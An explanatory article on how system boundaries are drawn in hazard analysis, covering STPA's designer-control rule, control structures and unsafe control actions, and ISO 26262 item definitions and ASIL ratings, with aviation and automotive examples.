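# Drawing the system boundary in STPA and other hazard analysis methods

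## What is a system boundary in hazard analysis?

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, usually done before the system operates. Engineers use it on aircraft, nuclear plants, chemical works and cars. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, describes it as identifying hazards and their causes, predicting how severe and how probable the results would be, and then removing or reducing the hazards. The analysis is most useful when it starts early, because flaws found late in development require costly rework.

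Before the search for hazards can start, someone has to draw the system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings. The analyst can treat things outside the boundary only as assumed conditions, not as parts that might themselves go wrong. The analysis leaves out anything the analyst neither includes in the system nor makes an assumption about.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a problem on the coast of Washington State that an analyst could miss by drawing the boundary too narrowly. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to take them ashore. No part of any car had failed. An analyst who drew the boundary around the car would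 have found that the device worked as intended, and one who drew it around the ferry would probably have treated the cars as cargo. To foresee the problem, an analyst had to include both the car and the ferry in the system, or at least list "on a moving deck" among the conditions a parked car would meet.

### The methods in brief

This account follows four engineering traditions, each with its own way of placing the line.

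STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is based on the idea that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between parts even when no part has failed. The analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and what feedback each controller receives, and searches it for control actions that could lead to harm.

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The part on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards that arise when those systems malfunction. Its first step is to define the "item", which is the system or combination of systems that carries out a vehicle function and to which engineers apply the standard. The standard sets out a process more than a technique, and Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) point out in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane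 Centering System* that it endorses no particular method of hazard analysis. They used both STPA and FMEA within that process.

A fault tree is a logic diagram that traces one unwanted event, the top event, back to combinations of more basic faults. Probabilistic risk assessment calculates how often to expect accidents by joining fault trees to event trees, which trace events forward from an initial mishap. The classic manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), grew out of a course for staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

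In FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), by contrast, the analyst starts with the parts, lists how each can fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. The name dates back to a 1949 US military standard.

The traditions also define "hazard" differently. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, defines a hazard more loosely, as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event. The STPA definition depends on a boundary, because analysts must know where the system ends and the environment begins to distinguish a system state from an environmental condition.

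### System, environment and interface

Vesely and colleagues define a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements". They use "deterministic" in an unusual sense, to mean only that the system can be identified. Their counterexample is Dante's Inferno, which the poet divided into levels but which is harder for an analyst to identify than the plumbing of a house. They concede that the definition has little practical use until the analyst specifies which aspect of the system's performance matters.

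Leveson and Thomas build that addition into the definition itself, describing a system as a set of things that act together as a whole to achieve some common goal. They drop the requirement that the parts interact or connect, so two things that do neither can belong to one system because they serve the same purpose. An analyst using this definition has to settle the purpose before placing the boundary, and may end up including things that no wire or pipe reaches. If interaction defined the system, the natural procedure would be to follow the wires and pipes outward.

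Under either definition, systems nest. A submarine in a flotilla is one element of a larger system, and it contains a propulsion system, a navigation system and a hull, each of which divides further. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's update of the 1981 manual, gives an example from the Space Shuttle's solid rocket booster. An analyst might call the mechanism that steers the booster's thrust a system, its auxiliary power unit a subsystem and the fuel pump in that unit a component. An engineer designing the pump would treat the pump itself as the system. The labels depend on the analyst's viewpoint, so two reports on the same booster may use them differently and both be correct.

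The environment is everything outside the boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it. Leveson and Thomas define it a little more narrowly, including only what can affect the system's state. The wider definition suits hazard analysis better because the people who get hurt are often outside the boundary and may have no influence on the system. The system's inputs are the environment's effects on it, and its outputs are its effects on the environment.

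An interface is a place where information, energy, material or action crosses a boundary. This may be the system's outer boundary, such as the socket where a telephone cord meets the wall, or a boundary between two subsystems. Vesely and colleagues think most of the trouble in studying systems comes from interfaces. One of them learned this as a young draughtsman on a project to design minesweepers. Separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing, and each drawing made sense within its group's boundary. When the office tried to combine the drawings for the gyro room, wiring and pipes ran into ventilation ducts, and the door would not open properly because a drain from the toilet on the deck above was in the way.

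The analyst therefore still has to describe what crosses the system boundary, even without analysing where it came from. According to a presentation on MIL-STD-882E from NDIA, the US defence industry's association, the search for hazards under that standard has to cover hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operational environment.

### How far out, and how far down

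Vesely and colleagues describe placing the external boundary as perhaps the most vital decision in defining a system, and they illustrate it with a desk telephone. The system could be the instrument alone, with its earpiece, cord and cradle. It could also include the line to the wall jack, the jack, the wires out to the pole and the junction box on the pole. Because nothing in the hardware marks where the system ends, the boundary could extend further still, to the lines and switching equipment of the district, the country or the world.

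Where to draw the boundary depends at least partly on the complaint. If a telephone's bell is too quiet to hear from a remote part of the house, the cause is almost certainly close to the telephone, so the boundary can be close too. If there is static on the line, the boundary has to be much further out, because static can enter at the jack, at the junction box or at an exchange miles away. An analyst who used the first boundary for the second complaint would take the telephone apart and correctly find that every part was in order, but wouldn't learn what caused the static.

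The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the system. The study could stop at the telephone's screws and transmitter, or continue down to molecules, atoms and nuclei. The smallest parts that an analysis distinguishes form its limit of resolution, also known as the internal boundary. The analyst assumes no knowledge of anything below that limit and looks only at how the chosen parts interact. The practical advice is firmer here than for the external boundary. An analysis meant to calculate a probability of failure should stop at components for which failure data exist. For example, a study of the reliability of a population of television sets can ignore everything microscopic.

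The external boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is, and the limit of resolution determines how detailed it is. An analyst can study a wide system coarsely or a narrow one in fine detail, but more detail does not make up for a boundary that is too narrow. For example, if the boundary encloses only the handset, a longer parts list will still omit the junction box.

Vesely and colleagues compare drawing a system boundary to classical thermodynamics, where a student draws a real or imaginary surface around a quantity of matter or a volume of space and tracks what passes through it. In both fields, the surface can be imaginary, and a bad choice of surface can make an easy problem very hard. But the comparison makes hazard analysis look more exact than it is, because thermodynamicists know beforehand that they must track mass and energy. Orders, false readings and misunderstandings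 can also cross the boundary of a ferry or a reactor, and analysts have no conservation law they can use to detect that they have missed one.

### Boundaries in time

An analysis also needs a time boundary. If the system is a car, for example, how its owner should maintain it depends on how long he plans to keep it. An owner who trades in his car every two years will sensibly maintain it differently from one who means to run it for as long as it lasts, because only the second has to deal with wear that shows up in the eighth year. The car's physical boundary is the same in both cases.

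The physical boundary can change over time. An airliner depends on a tug and its driver during pushback but not at cruising altitude. Vesely and colleagues therefore say the analyst should review the boundaries after each change of operating phase or design. Stamatelatos and colleagues include the design version and time period in the stated scope of a fault tree analysis, and add that a mission with several phases may need a separate top event for each.

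A failure can also change what is inside the system boundary without moving the boundary. When one engine of a four-engine aircraft stops, the aircraft is in effect a new system with different landing characteristics. When two stop, there are six possible new systems, one for each pair of stopped engines. Conclusions about the intact aircraft no longer hold for these new systems.

### A line that the analyst draws

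Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction, a model that the viewer conceives and applies to the physical world. Even a careful inspection of the equipment therefore will not show where the system ends. Their example is an airport. A traveller regards it as a way to get somewhere else. An airline uses it to take on and discharge passengers and cargo, so its "airport" contains check-in counters, ramps and taxiways. For the shopkeepers in the terminal, the parts that matter are shops and customers, and local government may have tax revenue in mind. These groups draw different boundaries for the same airport because their purposes differ, and none of the boundaries has to follow a fence or a wall.

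The same holds when a single engineer asks whether a machine will do its job, whether it could fail dangerously, and whether it will cost more than planned. Vesely and colleagues think it quite possible that the correct analyses of these three questions rest on three different definitions of the system. A boundary inherited from a cost or reliability study is therefore suspect in a safety study until somebody has checked it against the new question.

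Analysts still have grounds for choosing one boundary over another. The Handbook offers two tests for a proposed boundary, whether it is valid given the goal of the analysis and whether it is feasible. A boundary can pass one test and fail the other. Television reception depends on the state of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, so a viewer with a poor picture might well want to include the ionosphere in the analysis. No householder can carry out such a study, so it is more sensible to analyze only which way to point the antenna on the roof.

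The viewer in this example pulls the boundary in and lowers his claim to match. Vesely and colleagues insist on the second step. When money, time or staff run short, the analyst must move the boundaries in and also expect less information from the result. An analyst who shrinks the boundary but keeps the original question gets an answer that looks complete but is not. With a television, the result is a fuzzy picture. In a safety study, a factor left out because it was too hard to study, as the ionosphere was here, may be one that can kill people.

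Partly for this reason, the Handbook recommends that analysts fix the boundaries and the limit of resolution before they start and then keep to them. It acknowledges that they may have to make changes partway through, for instance if the system drawings turn out to be less detailed than expected. The report must record any such change. The boundaries and any later changes to them should form one of the report's main sections, so that readers can at least see what the analysts did not examine.

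An analyst who discloses the boundary must still decide where to draw it. A boundary that is too wide wastes effort, but one that is too narrow is worse because it excludes causes of harm, which no amount of rigour within the boundary can recover. Any probability the analysis yields can then be far too reassuring. The advice to suit the boundary to the question and the budget gives no stopping point in a case like the telephone network, where each piece of equipment leads on to another and any of them might matter. A method of hazard analysis therefore needs a further rule for placing its external boundary, such as STPA's advice to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control.

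## How does STPA decide what belongs to the system?

Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to include in the system the parts that its designers have some control over, and to treat the rest as environment. The analyst draws this external boundary in the first of STPA's four steps, while defining the purpose of the analysis. In the remaining steps, the analyst draws the control structure, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out the scenarios in which harm could follow.

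Their reason is that safety engineers want to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, and can only do that by changing things within their control. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the book on the accident model behind STPA, adds that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, so the analyst should choose the most useful one. It also says that nobody can expect designers to control a hazard outside their design space.

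In STPA, the analyst draws the system boundary around what designers can change, regardless of what else contributes to accidents. Wind can affect how many people a gas leak kills, but it is outside the boundary because designers can't change it. To account for such factors, the analyst lists losses and hazards separately, and only the hazards have to be states of the system.

### Losses and hazards

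Stakeholders such as users, operators and regulators name what they value, for example human life, a usable fleet of aircraft or a supply of electricity, and the analyst turns each value into a loss. A loss may depend on things that no designer controls. If the stakeholders exclude a loss, the analyst should record that decision.

Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to show how the boundary separates the two lists. Three things together might kill people: a release of radioactive material, a city nearby, and a wind blowing towards it. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say in where the city stands, but they can control the release. The deaths are therefore the loss, the release is the hazard, and the wind and the city belong to the environment. *Engineering a Safer World* puts the relation in one line:

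Hazard + Environmental Conditions ⇒ Accident (Loss)

The plus sign means only "together with". If the wind carries the release out to sea, there has been a hazard but no accident.

A system-level hazard has to meet three criteria:

- It is a state or condition of the whole system. A hydraulic leak is too small to qualify, because it is a possible cause of a hazard located in one component. Bad weather does not qualify either, because it is a state of the environment.
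- There is some worst-case environment in which it leads to a loss.
- It is a state that the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" meets the first two criteria and fails this one, since an aircraft that never flew would be of no use.

Pilots often call a mountain or a storm a hazard. Under the first criterion, the hazard becomes an aircraft flying too close to the mountain or an aircraft damaged by the storm. Designers can act on the reworded hazard by helping the crew stay clear of the weather or by building an airframe that withstands it. The new wording also leaves the cause open, which matters because an aircraft can fly into the ground under full control with every part working, and a search that begins with failed functions may miss that case. To keep the list manageable, Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level.

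The hazards an analysis lists depend on where the boundary is drawn. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of an automatic door, whose obvious hazard, taken alone, is closing on someone. In a building, the door could also trap people during a fire, so a designer might require it to open whenever anyone requests it. On a moving train, that requirement could let passengers fall onto the track. A designer who considered only the door could not tell which requirement was right. Leveson adds that no tool exists for identifying hazards and that the work depends on expertise and subjective judgement. The boundary rule does not change this, because it determines who must deal with a hazard after someone has thought of it.

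### The worst-case environment

Once the analyst has put the wind outside the boundary, they assume it will be as bad as it can be, without forecasting it or giving it a probability. A toxic release counts as a hazard even if the weather keeps the cloud away from people that day, because the same release could reach a town on another day.

The same assumption applies later, when the analyst examines individual commands. Suppose an aircraft's automatic braking system applies the brakes during a normal takeoff. If this happens early in the run, the pilots may notice, switch the system off and continue. If it happens just after V1, the speed beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing, and there is a strong tailwind, the aircraft may run off the runway. Leveson and Thomas do not debate which case is more likely. They also disregard safeguards at this stage. They still treat the main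 braking system's failure to brake as unsafe when there is a backup, because the backup might not work either and no engineer would deliberately design the main system to fail.

Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out for several reasons. Early in development there is no detailed design to calculate from, and software doesn't have a failure rate as a valve does. People are also poor at estimating how often unusual events occur. Leveson and Thomas say that teams on real projects have often dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely when they could plausibly occur. They cite the lithium-ion batteries on one type of aircraft. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

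One bad estimate does not show that all such estimates are worthless. The worst-case assumption also leaves a team unable to distinguish unlikely dangers from common ones. Analysts can still rank their findings by the severity of the associated losses. But if a plant has a town on one side and open sea on the other, they must treat a release the same way however rarely the wind blows towards the town.

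### Building a control structure

After setting the boundary, the analyst draws the control structure inside it. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate this on an airliner's wheel brakes, starting from the hazard that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground.

The analysts first ask what someone has to control to prevent the hazard, and identify deceleration, acceleration and steering. For deceleration, they derive a narrower hazard, that the aircraft slows too little after landing, after a rejected takeoff or while taxiing. They then invert this hazard to get the safety constraint that the aircraft must begin to decelerate within a certain number of seconds of landing or rejecting a takeoff, and at or above a certain rate. The designers supply the numbers later.

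Next, the analyst looks for subsystems that could enforce the constraint, such as wheel brakes and reverse thrust, and decides who or what commands them. In the example, the flight crew share command of the wheel brakes with an automatic controller, the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU). The analyst then assigns responsibilities to all three. The brakes must slow the wheels on command. The BSCU must apply the brakes when the crew request it, pulse them in a skid, and brake automatically on landing or after a rejected takeoff. The crew decide when and how to brake, set up the automatic braking, monitor it, and brake by hand if it malfunctions.

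The control actions follow from these responsibilities. The crew need a way to brake manually, a way to arm and set the BSCU, and a way to disarm it.

A controller also needs information. Its process model is its internal representation of the thing it controls and of any relevant surroundings. (For a person, the equivalent is a mental model.) The analyst works out what each process model has to contain and then what feedback could keep it accurate:

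| Responsibility of the BSCU | What its process model must represent | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes at the crew's request | Whether the crew are requesting braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial reference unit |
| Brake automatically on landing or rejected takeoff | Whether the aircraft has landed or the crew have rejected the takeoff | Weight on the wheels, throttle lever angle |

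The crew must step in when the BSCU malfunctions, so the diagram also includes a line for a fault signal from the BSCU to the cockpit. Every element is included because at least one hazard makes it necessary.

The finished diagram contains at least five kinds of element: controllers, control actions, feedback, controlled processes, and other inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback. Height on the page represents authority, so commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. An arrow shows that a channel exists or will exist, not that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is true.

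Beginners sometimes find it hard to tell control from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic controllers respond, but the pilot has no authority over them, so the declaration counts as feedback. Control involves making decisions to achieve a goal and usually supervising the levels below. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing control with influence rarely matters much. If the analyst labels a command as feedback, they will not consider in the third step what happens when it is late or missing, but they will find the same scenario in the fourth step, when they examine late and missing feedback.

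The analyst adds detail in stages. The first diagram shows the crew, the aircraft's automation and a few subsystems. A later one shows the BSCU inside the wheel brake system, another shows an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller inside the BSCU, and still later ones show individual valves. Each stage makes the limit of resolution finer but leaves the external boundary where it was. Much of the detail can wait for later diagrams. A command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but the first diagram shows that whole path as a single arrow. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting before anyone has chosen this equipment, so that the analysis can shape the choice.

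The arrows in a control structure stand for functional relationships, so the diagram does not typically capture purely physical or geometric ones, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. Two hydraulic lines that run side by side through the same bay exchange no commands or information, so the diagram has no arrow between them, although one fragment could cut both. The analyst can recover some physical causes in the fourth step, which covers problems such as lost hydraulic pressure and failed power supplies. In the 2013 battery malfunctions, a smoke-removal system depended on a power unit that the same malfunction shut down, so the valves could not open and the smoke was not effectively directed outside the cabin. An analyst could draw that power supply as one of the "other inputs". The analyst also needs a drawing of the physical layout to find where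 heat, fragments or leaking fluid could pass between neighbouring components.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step the analyst takes each control action in the diagram and asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen, and the automatic brakes supply an example of each:

- The controller does not provide the action. The BSCU fails to brake during the landing roll.
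- The controller provides it when it should not, or in the wrong amount or direction. The BSCU brakes during a normal takeoff, or brakes harder on one side after landing.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or out of order. The BSCU starts braking too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The BSCU releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to a safe taxiing speed.

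Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as "provably complete". The claim is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim applies only to commands that the analyst has already drawn. If the diagram omits the automatic brakes, the analyst will never ask what happens when they act late. The categories also don't supply the circumstances, so somebody has to think of "during a normal takeoff" before the second entry can go on the list.

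STPA includes some checks for an incomplete diagram. The analyst should confirm that each physical process has a controller, that each responsibility has the control actions it requires, and that each controller receives the feedback it needs. An analysis can start with as little as one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and then show what else the design requires. These checks work when the missing element leaves a visible gap, such as a responsibility that nobody has the means to carry out. They don't reveal a controller that no one has thought of and whose responsibilities no one has written down.

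The third step can also expose an error in the first. Every unsafe control action must trace back to at least one hazard on the list. Suppose the list covers only braking that is too weak, and the analyst notices that the BSCU might brake before touchdown, which could burst a tire. No hazard on the list covers this, so the analyst works out what state of the whole aircraft the action would produce and either adds that state to the list or rewords an existing hazard to include it. Leveson and Thomas expect such revisions and treat the early list as provisional. An analyst can therefore begin with a short list and correct it later, but only if someone notices the unsafe action.

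### How the environment comes back in

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons why an unsafe action might occur, and why a correct action might have no effect. Some of these reasons are entirely inside the system. For example, the measured wheel speed may drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working. The BSCU may then register the aircraft as stationary and stop braking, even though no component has failed.

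Other explanations involve conditions outside the system. On a wet runway, the wheels can hydroplane and turn too slowly for the BSCU to register a landing. Even if the BSCU does brake, wheels sliding on water will not slow the aircraft. A crosswind can cause the sensors to give conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground. In a similar case in Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, increased engine power. The aircraft accelerated forwards and eventually hit a highway embankment.

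The worst-case assumption does not help the analyst find conditions like these. It covers what the environment does after a hazard has arisen, when the analyst can suppose that the wind is blowing towards the town. When the environment helps cause the hazard, the analyst has to think of the specific condition, such as a wet runway or a crosswind. The rental cars stranded on the Washington ferry involve both situations. An analyst could list "the car cannot move when its driver needs it to" as a hazard without thinking of ferries, because some worst place to be stuck always exists, but would have to think of a moving deck to find the cause.

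Under the boundary rule, analysts still need to study the system's surroundings. Leveson and Thomas allow the first control structure to include the environment where the system will operate, while later versions mainly cover what the designers can change.

### When several organizations share control

To apply the rule, the analyst must know who the designers are. *Engineering a Safer World* applies it to a chemical plant. The plant's designers can prevent a toxic release, but they cannot control the weather or, usually, where people live, which may change over the years as workers move closer to their jobs or buyers look for cheap land. Local or state government may be able to control the use of that land and the preparations for an emergency. For the plant's designers, it is convenient to draw the boundary around the plant and treat an uncontrolled release as the hazard. A boundary that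 also includes the local authorities adds other hazards and more remedies, including zoning laws, evacuation and medical care.

What counts as "some control" also changes over the course of a project. A company choosing a site for a plant can avoid building near a city, but once the plant is built, its engineers have to take the city as given. Under the same rule, the distance to the nearest houses would therefore be inside the boundary at the start of the project and outside it a few years later.

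Leveson addresses the problem of shared control by adding levels. Each system can be part of a larger system, which can control larger hazards. Designers at each level are responsible for what they can control and for any safety requirements passed down from the level above. Leveson expects these responsibilities to overlap. For example, a regulator and a plant designer may both be concerned with the same release, the regulator through approvals and inspections and the designer through the design itself.

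Two such boundaries can partly overlap, as they do in air traffic. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that most commercial aircraft carry, warns pilots of nearby traffic. *Engineering a Safer World* lists six hazards that the TCAS designers considered and eight for air traffic control on the ground. Both lists include two aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation, but only the ground list includes an aircraft entering a runway without clearance. The TCAS list also includes interference with ground control. That hazard did not exist before TCAS was installed, and the designers could find it only by looking at the larger system that TCAS would join.

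Leveson also argues that a wider boundary gives a team more ways to control a hazard. A team might control a spacecraft launch hazard through the spacecraft, the launch site, the procedures, the launch control system or some mixture of these. If the boundary encloses only the spacecraft, its designers must control the whole hazard there, which may require heavy compromises elsewhere in the design. With a wider boundary, the team might find that changing a procedure controls most of the hazard.

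Adding a level is harder when the parties are equals. Leveson and Thomas take an example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which an aircraft's flap controller sends other systems a "flaps extended" signal. The signal could mean that the flaps have reached their first position, that they have left the fully raised position, or that the pilot has moved the lever. These are not equivalent, because the flaps leave the raised position almost at once but may take five to ten seconds to reach the first position, and after a hydraulic failure the lever may move while the flaps do not. If the flap team changes how it computes the signal, the interface specification can stay the same, and the teams that use the signal may never hear of the change. Yet only those teams can judge whether it is dangerous. Each team could draw its boundary as the rule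 directs and still miss the problem, because the danger comes from how their systems interact. Somebody with enough authority to make all the teams respond has to analyse the aircraft as a whole.

The reply therefore works only if a higher level exists and accepts the task. An aircraft manufacturer can fill this role for two of its own teams, but when separate organizations connect systems they designed independently, there may be no one to fill it. Leveson warns that safety constraints built into the original systems may not control the hazards of the combination, and recommends analyzing the larger sociotechnical system, which includes people and institutions as well as equipment. She does not say who must do this analysis when nobody owns the combined system. Under the designer-control rule, each organization then has good grounds for leaving the hazard to someone else.

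### Guidance since 2018

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, still has the analyst separate the system from its environment in the first step. He also lists four conditions for control, taken from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to find out the system's state, and have a model of the system. Thomas applies these conditions to the controllers in a diagram, but they also help clarify the vague phrase "some control". A county that can order an evacuation but receives no word of a toxic release meets the second condition and fails the third. In Leveson's chemical plant example, the designers' duty to supply the information needed for emergency planning would help the county meet the third condition.

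SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, has published formal standards for STPA. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), known as J3187, first appeared in 2022 and gives advice on how to apply the method in any industry. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), or J3307, defines the terms, steps and expected deliverables. Vernacchia (2025), who chaired the task force that wrote both documents, explains in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that J3307 covers what an analysis requires and J3187 covers how to do it. J3307 requires the analyst to document the deliverables of every sub-step, and an appendix applies the steps at different levels of abstraction.

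Beyond aircraft and cars, the standard covers regulators, suppliers, organizational processes and the upkeep of services such as Google Maps, where the controlled process is a virtual map made entirely of data. Leveson's textbook *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* (2023) similarly covers hazard analysis together with management, operations and the legal setting. As the range of uses widens, a single design team will less often control everything that matters.

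Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, written for teams that apply STPA to a software project, makes the most specific addition. It repeats the designer-control rule and notes that a boundary may mark only a division of responsibility. For an application, the operating system and the processor can both be part of the environment. The analysis may then not show the people who might get hurt, because software harms no one until it is run in a vehicle or some other setting. Under the glossary, a hazard the team cannot control may be out of scope, but the team should document it anyway, since others may need to manage the risk by other means. This solves part of the problem of shared control, because a hazard outside one team's boundary stays on record. It is still unmanaged until an organization that can act on it reads the record and does so.

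## What must an ISO 26262 item definition settle?

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from something the whole vehicle does, such as staying in its lane, and then identify the equipment that does it, which is called the item. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) quotes the 2018 definition, which also allows an item to carry out only "part of a function at the vehicle level". Engineers describe the item in a document called the item definition, which they write before the hazard analysis because the analysis depends on it.

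The item definition describes behaviour without technical detail. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the hardware and software that produce this behaviour must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. A camera cannot be an item on its own, because it does not make the vehicle do anything.

### Why the function belongs to the whole vehicle

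ISO adapted the standard from IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), the guideline to the first edition, explains why IEC 61508 did not suit cars. IEC 61508 is designed for "equipment under control", such as an industrial plant, where engineers can put the safety functions in a separate protection system. Engineers cannot always do this in a car, because its safety depends on how the ordinary control systems behave. An airbag, for example, protects people in a crash but can hurt them if it inflates at any other time, so engineers cannot draw one boundary around the dangerous machine and another around the equipment that makes it safe.

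Harm also becomes visible only at the vehicle level. Frese, Hatebur and Aryus, in *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems*, give the example of an electric steering column lock that engages when it should not. The effect on the system is a locked column, and the effect on the vehicle is that nobody can steer it. They advise engineers to describe the hazard by what someone could observe at the vehicle level. The column should be locked when the car is parked, so engineers cannot tell from the state of the lock alone whether anyone is in danger.

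In STPA, a hazard is a state of what the analyst has put inside the system boundary. An ISO 26262 item may consist of a few sensors and a controller, but its hazards are states of the whole car, including parts outside the item.

### What the document must contain

The requirements are in the fifth clause of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, summarize them, and Lindland (2023), in *ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 3)*, goes through them one by one. Engineers first collect what they know and require of the item:

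- the laws and standards that apply to it
- its behaviour at the vehicle level, including its operating modes
- the quality, performance and availability it needs
- constraints on it, such as its dependence on other items and on the operating environment
- what could happen if it falls short, including failures and hazards already known
- what the actuators can do, or what the engineers assume they can do

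They then define the item's boundary, its interfaces and their assumptions about how it interacts with everything else. For this they have to consider:

- which elements make up the item
- how its behaviour is likely to affect the vehicle
- what other items and elements need from it
- what it needs from them
- how the functions are shared out among the systems involved
- which operational scenarios affect the way it works

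Lindland's examples of operating modes include highway driving, a car wash and being towed. A system on standby must be ready to give a safe command as soon as someone activates it, and in some modes engineers must prevent it from commanding the vehicle at all. An item definition for the anti-theft device in the Washington rental cars could have listed "carried on a ferry" as a mode, and engineers would then have had to decide whether the device should be active in that mode.

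The required availability also depends on the function. Lindland imagines a lane centering system that can work out where to steer 91% of the time. That might be good enough while the driver's hands are on the wheel, but he thinks emergency crash avoidance has to be available all the time.

ISO widened the purpose of the item definition in 2018. In the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), the purpose was to describe the item and its relations with the environment and other items. The 2018 wording, which Steimle and colleagues quote, adds the driver and specifies that these relations are "at the vehicle level". One requirement in the 2011 text also equated the item's environment with other items and elements. The 2011 text covered roads and weather separately, through the operating constraints and scenarios.

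Practitioners disagree about whether to revise the item definition later. Frese and colleagues, writing about the first edition, call it a "snapshot" taken at the start of a safety project. They would update it when someone adds, changes or removes a function, but not when the team derives new safety requirements. Lindland calls it a living document and would update it after every later stage, partly because the hazard analysis will reveal things that the first version missed. That is a good reason, since a team that never corrects an omission will repeat it in all later work. But if the team also adds each new safety measure to the item definition, readers can no longer tell what the item was before those measures. A dated record of each change would largely meet both concerns, and the Fault Tree Handbook recommends one for changes to the boundary.

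### The boundary of a lane centering system

Becker and colleagues defined the scope of an automated lane centering system, which steers continuously to keep a car on a chosen path within its lane. The system is not based on any one manufacturer's design. The table shows the main entries.

| Inside the item | Crosses the boundary | Outside the item |
|---|---|---|
| Control module | In: speed, yaw rate, roll rate and lateral acceleration | Steering system |
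| Lane detection sensors, satellite positioning and road maps | In: steering wheel angle and torque, brake pedal position, turn signal | Brake and stability control system |
| Driver, switches, instrument display and sensors that monitor the driver | In: requests from other systems to suspend lane centering or move the car sideways | Active differential, which can turn the car by driving its wheels unequally |
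| Wiring and data links between these parts | Out: requests for steering torque or for a change in yaw rate | Other automated functions, such as lane changing |

The control module uses the sensor data to work out a reference path, then compares that path with the car's position and heading. It calculates the sideways adjustment needed and converts this into a request to the steering system, such as a torque request. The steering system arbitrates between that request, the driver's steering and requests from other systems, then turns the wheels. The item therefore ends at the request. Becker and colleagues treat the steering system as a black box and assume that it works.

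The details of an interface can matter on both sides. A manufacturer may limit the torque that lane centering can request, for instance to three newton-metres in either direction, so that the driver can overpower it, but the same limit may prevent the system from following a sharp curve. An engineer who recorded only that "a torque request" crosses the boundary would miss this conflict.

Most of the exclusions are kinds of failure. The lane camera is part of the item, but the analysis excludes a failure to see the lane in poor light unless the electronics have malfunctioned. The study covers requests from an automatic lane change function, but not the failures in that function that could make a request wrong. A reader who looked only at the block diagram would think the analysis covered more than it does.

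Becker and colleagues refer readers to companion reports on the steering and braking systems, including one on steer-by-wire. They list the active differential as a system that might carry out lane centering requests, but their project did not analyse it separately. A manufacturer that used it this way would have to do that analysis.

They also explain what to do when an assumption doesn't hold. For example, they assume that the brake and stability control module supplies vehicle speed. If another component supplies it, the speed requirements apply to that component instead. They also assume the same basic architecture at every level of automation, and warn that the results may not apply to a highly automated vehicle with a different one. With these notes, a later team can check which conclusions still hold for its car.

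### How the surroundings come back in

Once engineers have defined the item, they consider how it could malfunction in different operational situations, such as driving fast on a motorway. They rate each combination of hazard and situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0, for situations so unlikely that the standard calls them "incredible", to E4, for situations with a high probability. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

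A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ASIL D brings the strictest requirements and ASIL A the lightest, while "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For ratings of 1 and above, the entries in the table follow a simple sum:

S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM.

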